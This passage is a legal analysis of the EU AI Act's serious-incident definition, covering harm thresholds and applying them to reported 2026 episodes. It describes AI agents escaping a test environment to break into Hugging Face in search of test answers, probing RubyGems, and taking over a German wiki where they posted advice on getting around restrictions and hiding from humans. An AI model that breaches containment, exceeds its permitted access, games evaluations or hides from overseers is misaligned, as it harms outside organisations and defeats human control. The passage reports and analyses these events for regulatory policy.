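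This doesn't mean an infringement has to be large in scale. The 10,000 CVs are already a large-scale case, but a trivial one because nobody loses anything. Requiring a significant interference would exclude it without any test of scale. One fault that affects many people also would not necessarily produce many reports, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction, regardless of the number of victims. A tool that rejects 5,000 women for the same reason could reasonably lead to a single report.

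The wording of the Act also gives the scale requirement little support. The Commission derives its filter from a narrow reading of "intended to protect fundamental rights", but those words determine which laws count, not how many people a breach must affect. Where the legislature wanted a breach to be widespread, it wrote a separate definition, "widespread infringement", which requires effects across several Member States. The Commission can still rely on the term "serious incident", since courts sometimes use the ordinary meaning of a defined term to interpret its definition. That supports a test of seriousness, but a breach can be serious even if it affects only one person.

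The draft is also inconsistent. One of its examples of indirect causation is a credit-scoring case in which one person is refused a loan. That refusal could only fall under limb (c), and it is not large in scale. The example deserves limited weight, because the Commission was using it to explain causation and doesn't mention any law that the lender broke. Still, a provider who reads only that paragraph will reach a different conclusion from one who reads only the paragraph on fundamental rights.

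The OECD's stricter definition avoids this problem because it requires a "serious" violation or breach and does not mention scale. The table compares the three approaches, assuming that each event breaches EU law.

| Event | Wording of limb (c) | Commission's draft | OECD's "serious" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool rejects one woman's job application because of her sex | Counts | Does not count | Arguable |
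| Police hold an innocent man for a week after a false face match | Counts | Does not count, because it affects one person | Probably counts |
| A tool used by 300 employers rejects women | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A tool keeps 10,000 CVs for one day too long | Counts | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |

The false arrest is the hardest case for the Commission. Few interferences with a person's rights are more serious than a week in a cell, yet the draft would not count it as a serious incident until the same thing had happened to many others. If an authority learns about a faulty face-recognition system only then, it has not received the early warning that the Commission wants Article 73 to provide.

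The "large scale" requirement is also hard for deployers to apply, and they often see an infringement first. "Large scale" could refer to the number of people affected, the share of those the system assessed, or the number of organisations using it, and the Commission does not say which. Suppose an employer with 40 applicants notices that its recruitment tool has rejected all 12 women. Twelve people is a small number, but it is every woman who applied, and the employer can't know whether the tool is doing the same at 299 other companies. If each of the 300 employers decides that it has too few cases for a serious incident, none of them will report one. Article 26(5) separately requires deployers to inform the provider when they have reason to think that the system may present a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights, so the provider may still hear of the problem. The provider's own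 monitoring should catch some of these patterns, but it may depend on data from deployers.

Limb (c) is best read as requiring a significant interference, with scale as one sign of significance. The Commission's footnote on seriousness supports this reading because it makes scale a factor to consider but not a condition. A court could still hold that every infringement counts, since limb (c) does not contain the word "serious". Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a provider whose system has gravely harmed one person's rights should not rely on the draft as a reason for not reporting it.

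### Limb (d): serious harm to property

The European Commission considers property damage serious if it impairs an object's usability or substance so badly that nobody can use the object for its intended purpose any more. The amount of damage, the repair cost and the loss in value are not decisive, but they "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price".

Suppose an AI controller runs a packaging machine too fast and damages it. The machine cost €40,000, so the minimum is €2,000, and a €2,500 repair exceeds it. If the machine still packs boxes, but more noisily, the damage may still fail the main test because the machine remains usable. If the machine can't run until a mechanic fixes it, the damage passes that test too. The Commission also considers how permanent the damage is, so a quick and complete repair would weigh against calling it serious.

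If the machine stops because a €900 part breaks, it is useless until the replacement arrives, but the cost of the part is below the minimum. The factory might stand idle for a week and lose far more than the machine is worth. The Commission lists "ripple effects" among the factors to consider, along with cultural or historical significance and the effect on people's livelihood or quality of life. But the words "in any case" suggest that the 5% minimum applies regardless of those factors, unless "the amount of damage" includes lost production.

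A percentage also gives odd results for very expensive or very cheap property. For a wind farm that cost €1 billion, the minimum is €50 million, so damage of €40 million would not count. For a €100 bicycle, the minimum is €5. The purchase price can be badly out of date. A house bought for €30,000 in 1975 would have a minimum of €1,500, whatever it is worth now. An inherited painting may have no purchase price. Replacement value would be a better basis, and a fixed sum above which damage always counts would solve the problem with the wind farm.

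The test works best for physical objects. It is hard to apply to a company's deleted files or to money that an AI system sends to the wrong account, since neither has a purchase price or an obvious repair cost. The Commission doesn't say whether such losses count as harm to "property".

### Limb (d): serious harm to the environment

For the environment, the Commission relies on other EU laws. It cites the Environmental Liability Directive for what can suffer damage, namely protected species and habitats, water and land. For how bad the damage must be, it takes four criteria from the Environmental Crime Directive, citing Article 3(5):

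- the condition of the environment beforehand
- whether the damage is short-term, medium-term or long-lasting
- its extent
- whether it is reversible

These criteria have no numerical thresholds, so applying them requires an overall judgement. Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and releases solvent into a river. The harm is serious if the river is a protected spawning ground and the fish need five years to recover along 20 kilometres. It probably isn't serious if the solvent instead reaches a short stretch of an already polluted canal and is gone within days. Reversibility is only one factor, so the harm to the river can qualify even though the river eventually recovers, whereas under limb (b) a full recovery would normally rule the event out.

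The Commission makes this standard less clear by mentioning two others. It refers to the most serious environmental crimes, which involve widespread damage that is also irreversible or long-lasting, and few AI incidents would reach that level. It then adds that serious harm "could include" contamination of environmental resources or disruption of natural ecosystems, but sets no minimum, so the canal would qualify. The four criteria fall between these two standards and are the most usable part of the draft on this point.

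## Applying the definition to general-purpose AI models and the 2026 incidents

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents even when the product involved is not high-risk. Article 55(1)(c) requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later.

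### A duty on models and a definition about systems

Article 55 is about models, whereas Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system". A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as an interface, instructions and tools. The Act doesn't explain how a definition written for systems applies to the duty in Article 55.

Often this makes no difference. If a shop builds its customer-service chatbot on another company's model and the chatbot gives lethal advice, the shop doesn't have to report the death, but the model's provider probably does if the model is one with systemic risk. Under Recital 115, the provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which supports this reading. However, the provider may never hear about the death.

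The mismatch causes more trouble when no system is running. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the theft could be very dangerous, but no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has suffered any of the listed harms. As Article 3(49) is worded, there is no serious incident unless someone uses the stolen copy to do harm.

### The guidelines, the Code of Practice and the template

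The Commission addressed this gap in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. None of the four categories in Article 3(49) mentions cybersecurity, and the list is closed. The Commission has in effect added a fifth category, which a court could reject.

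The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a deadline for these breaches. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents, with deadlines close to those of Article 73.

| Event | Initial report under the Code | Report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
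| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No such category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 55 sets no limit in days, although Fortune (2026) attributed limits of 15 days and two days to it. A provider that hasn't signed the Code only has to report "without undue delay". OpenAI is a full signatory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

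The Commission also published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow Commitment 9. Both the Commission and the Code state that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this gives a provider less reason to argue that a doubtful event falls below the threshold. This assurance also makes a report weak evidence that the provider thought it had to file one.

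### The Hugging Face breach, limb by limb

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking abilities got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test.

The intrusion easily meets the opening words of the definition, but it is harder to link it to one of the listed harms. The models were acting as agents with tools that let them run commands, so they were part of an AI system. That system clearly behaved unexpectedly, and its behaviour led directly to the intrusion.

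Limb (a) doesn't apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes "limited monetary harm and no physical injury".

Limb (b) seems a closer fit, but it probably isn't met either. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service. Those machines are critical infrastructure only if they are necessary for an essential service. One could argue that they qualify because some companies depend on Hugging Face enough. Even then, the disruption doesn't seem to have been irreversible, since the published accounts don't describe destroyed equipment or records that nobody could restore.

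Limb (c) depends most on facts that could still change. If the models had read users' private data, data-protection law would be the obvious place to look for an infringement. Two machine-written entries in the OECD's incident monitor describe the data theft differently, but both can be right. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models stole no customer data. A later entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), mentions "data exfiltration" and four other breached platforms, but the data could be test answers rather than customer data. If one of those four platforms turned out to hold personal data that the models copied, limb (c) would need to be reassessed.

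A 2013 directive requires Member States to make hacking a crime, so the break-in itself arguably also breached EU law. But that directive is mainly about fighting crime, and it covers intentional acts, while OpenAI doesn't appear to have intended the attack.

Limb (d) is unlikely to apply either. Hugging Face must have spent time and money investigating and repairing the breach, but the Commission's draft test for property is whether an object has become unusable. A server that engineers can clean and restart will rarely meet that test.

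On the known facts, the breach meets none of the four limbs, and Fischer and Presta reach the same tentative conclusion. It would qualify under the wider cybersecurity reading, however. Axios reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, which is hard to call anything other than a serious cybersecurity breach.

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to protect their own models and physical infrastructure, so one could object that "cybersecurity breach" only means a failure of the provider's own security. OpenAI's incident would probably still count under that reading, because its models broke out of its own test environment before they broke into someone else's servers.

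The wider reading may also explain an apparent contradiction between two commentaries. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article when they write that the definition arguably wouldn't cover the breach. Both statements can be true if the duty to report comes from the guidelines and the Code rather than the definition's four limbs.

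### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exclusion likely puts the breach outside the reporting rules. The test was internal and the model was unreleased, while Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market.

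Two models took part, though. Arnold and Llerena identify them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, says GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. If it was already on the EU market when the test ran, the test did not come "before" its release and the exemption doesn't apply. OpenAI had turned off its production safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, for the test. Turning off these filters probably didn't make GPT-5.6 Sol a different model in law.

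It also matters which model caused the breach. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model it never released was chiefly responsible. If that model would have broken into Hugging Face on its own, GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, fails the but-for test, and its involvement does little to bring the breach under the definition.

The exemption matters most for the unreleased model. Real-world testing is not exempt, but MLex (2026) observes that it is unclear how that exception applies when a model escapes from a test meant to stay contained. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental break-in.

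It doesn't look much like "testing" of any kind either. The exemption lets developers experiment without following product rules, which makes sense as long as the experiment affects only the developer. That reason no longer applies once a model is inside another company's servers. The rest of the Act offers some support for this reading. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks from the *development* of their models as well as from their use, and recital 115 mentions serious incidents that development causes. Neither settles the matter, because a recital can't override an article and Article 55(1)(b) may only concern models that are later released.

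Küsters compares the situation with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents from pre-market tests. In September 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called on the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it reads the exemption.

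There are therefore two defensible answers on whether OpenAI had to report the breach:

- **No.** The breach caused none of the four listed harms, guidelines can't add a fifth, and the model mainly responsible was still in testing.
- **Yes.** The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches, a released model took part, and an exemption for testing shouldn't cover an attack on an outside company.

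On the binding text alone, the better reading seems to be that this was not a "serious incident", mainly because it does not appear to fit any of the four categories of harm in Article 3(49). The testing exemption is a weaker reason. A company that has signed the Code of Practice should still report it, because the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI did notify the AI Office.

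### The RubyGems and German wiki episodes

Two other episodes became public in September 2026, and both are further from meeting the definition. One involved RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

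If OpenAI is right, no version of the definition covers what happened. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, it was a near miss, which the text excludes even under the wider reading, because that reading still requires a breach. The RubyGems case would be reportable under the wider reading only if the agents got in and the breach was serious.

OpenAI's agents turned DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, into a message board. Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports more than 18,000 posts, including shared answers and advice on getting around restrictions and hiding from humans.

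Hennis goes through the four limbs and finds that the event doesn't obviously meet any of them. It also doesn't fit well as a cybersecurity breach. Anyone can edit DSEwiki, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), so the main limit the agents overstepped was OpenAI's instruction to read and not write. That is an alarming loss of control, but very different from breaking into a protected network. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI treated the episode as "misalignment", meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and handled the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident.

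Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the Commission. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* cites a Commission spokesperson on 7 September as saying that it did, and Fortune gives the same account. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, says that it did not.

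The spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists, "We have indeed received an incident report," but didn't name the incident in that sentence. He could have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, but this is unlikely because he was answering questions about the wiki and had just said that the EU was "fully aware of the incident". Euractiv doesn't attribute its statement about the wiki to the Commission. OpenAI therefore probably did report the wiki episode, though a clear written statement from the Commission would be better evidence.

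The RubyGems case is clearer. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report.

| Episode | Four limbs | Wider cybersecurity reading | Did OpenAI report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not met, on known facts | Met | Yes |
| RubyGems | Not met | Met only if the agents got in and the breach was serious | No, as of 18 September 2026 |
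| German wiki | Not met | Doubtful | Probably |

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only the gravest case. That inference is much weaker if OpenAI also reported the wiki case, because it would then have reported an event that probably met no version of the definition and left out one whose facts it disputed.

Outsiders also can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", assuming it had to report at all, because Regnier wouldn't disclose when the report arrived. The agents took over the wiki in the spring, and OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September.

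### The AI Office's information requests

The AI Office can ask about these events without first deciding whether they were serious incidents. Under Article 91, it can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the first of three escalating powers and notes that a provider can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

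The office gained these powers on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. At the end of that month it reportedly sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Mondaq, 2026). It asked how they test models for cybersecurity risks, what stops a model from taking unsanctioned actions, and what they do when a model breaches containment. The office was interested in Anthropic because one of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer.

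In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the recipients in her Dublin speech. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

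By late November the Commission was still collecting information. According to Uuk's summary of the latest reporting, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about how many incidents there had been is particularly useful because the companies may have to describe events they never considered serious enough to report.

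Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, wants the AI Office to obtain access to models and evaluate them independently, so that it relies less on what companies report about themselves. His co-chair, Michael McNamara, thinks the Act already provides the necessary powers but that the office needs more staff and resources to use them.

### Proposals for wider reporting, and the objections

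Better enforcement can't make a company report something that the definition leaves out. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, therefore recommends changing the reporting rules in the EU and in US states. Two of its seven recommendations bear directly on the disputes above: making near misses reportable, and including incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

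A duty to report near misses would cover the RubyGems incident if the researchers are right about what the agents attempted. It might also cover the wiki incident, depending on whether lawmakers defined a near miss by what the agents could have done next. Including internal use would settle the dispute over Article 2(8) for cases like the Hugging Face incident.

The other recommendations include independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Tracing matters because a company can't report an incident that it doesn't know its model caused. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned only five days later that OpenAI's models were responsible.

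Arnold and Llerena instead want the reporting duty to depend on how much an event would teach the authorities about the risks, so unexpected behaviour or a security failure could be enough without any harm. US state laws show how hard this is to write down. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and one of the four categories, a model deceiving its developer to escape control, requires no actual harm. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI.

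BSA's concern about the volume of reports under the Article 73 draft applies more strongly to models in testing than to finished products, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests. If every attempt to cheat on a test counted as a near miss, the few important reports would be hard to find among the rest. A rule could avoid most of this problem by covering only cases where a model affects, or nearly affects, something outside the developer's own systems.

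Wider reporting could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a duty arises only when a risk assessment finds something, a company can avoid it by assessing less carefully. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for assessments to address this, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

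Confidentiality is a harder problem for internal models, because a useful report may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Speed can also be a problem, since the people who have to write the report may also be trying to stop the incident. Arnold and Llerena propose a short initial notice in urgent cases, with the details to follow once the company has dealt with the incident.

The EU could make part of this change without amending the Act. Hennis points out that the Code already mentions near misses in three places, including as a possible reason for a signatory to reassess its safety framework. Adding them to Commitment 9 would be a modest step, but it would bind only companies that sign the Code and wouldn't help when the provider fails to notice the event. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed both the wiki and RubyGems episodes.
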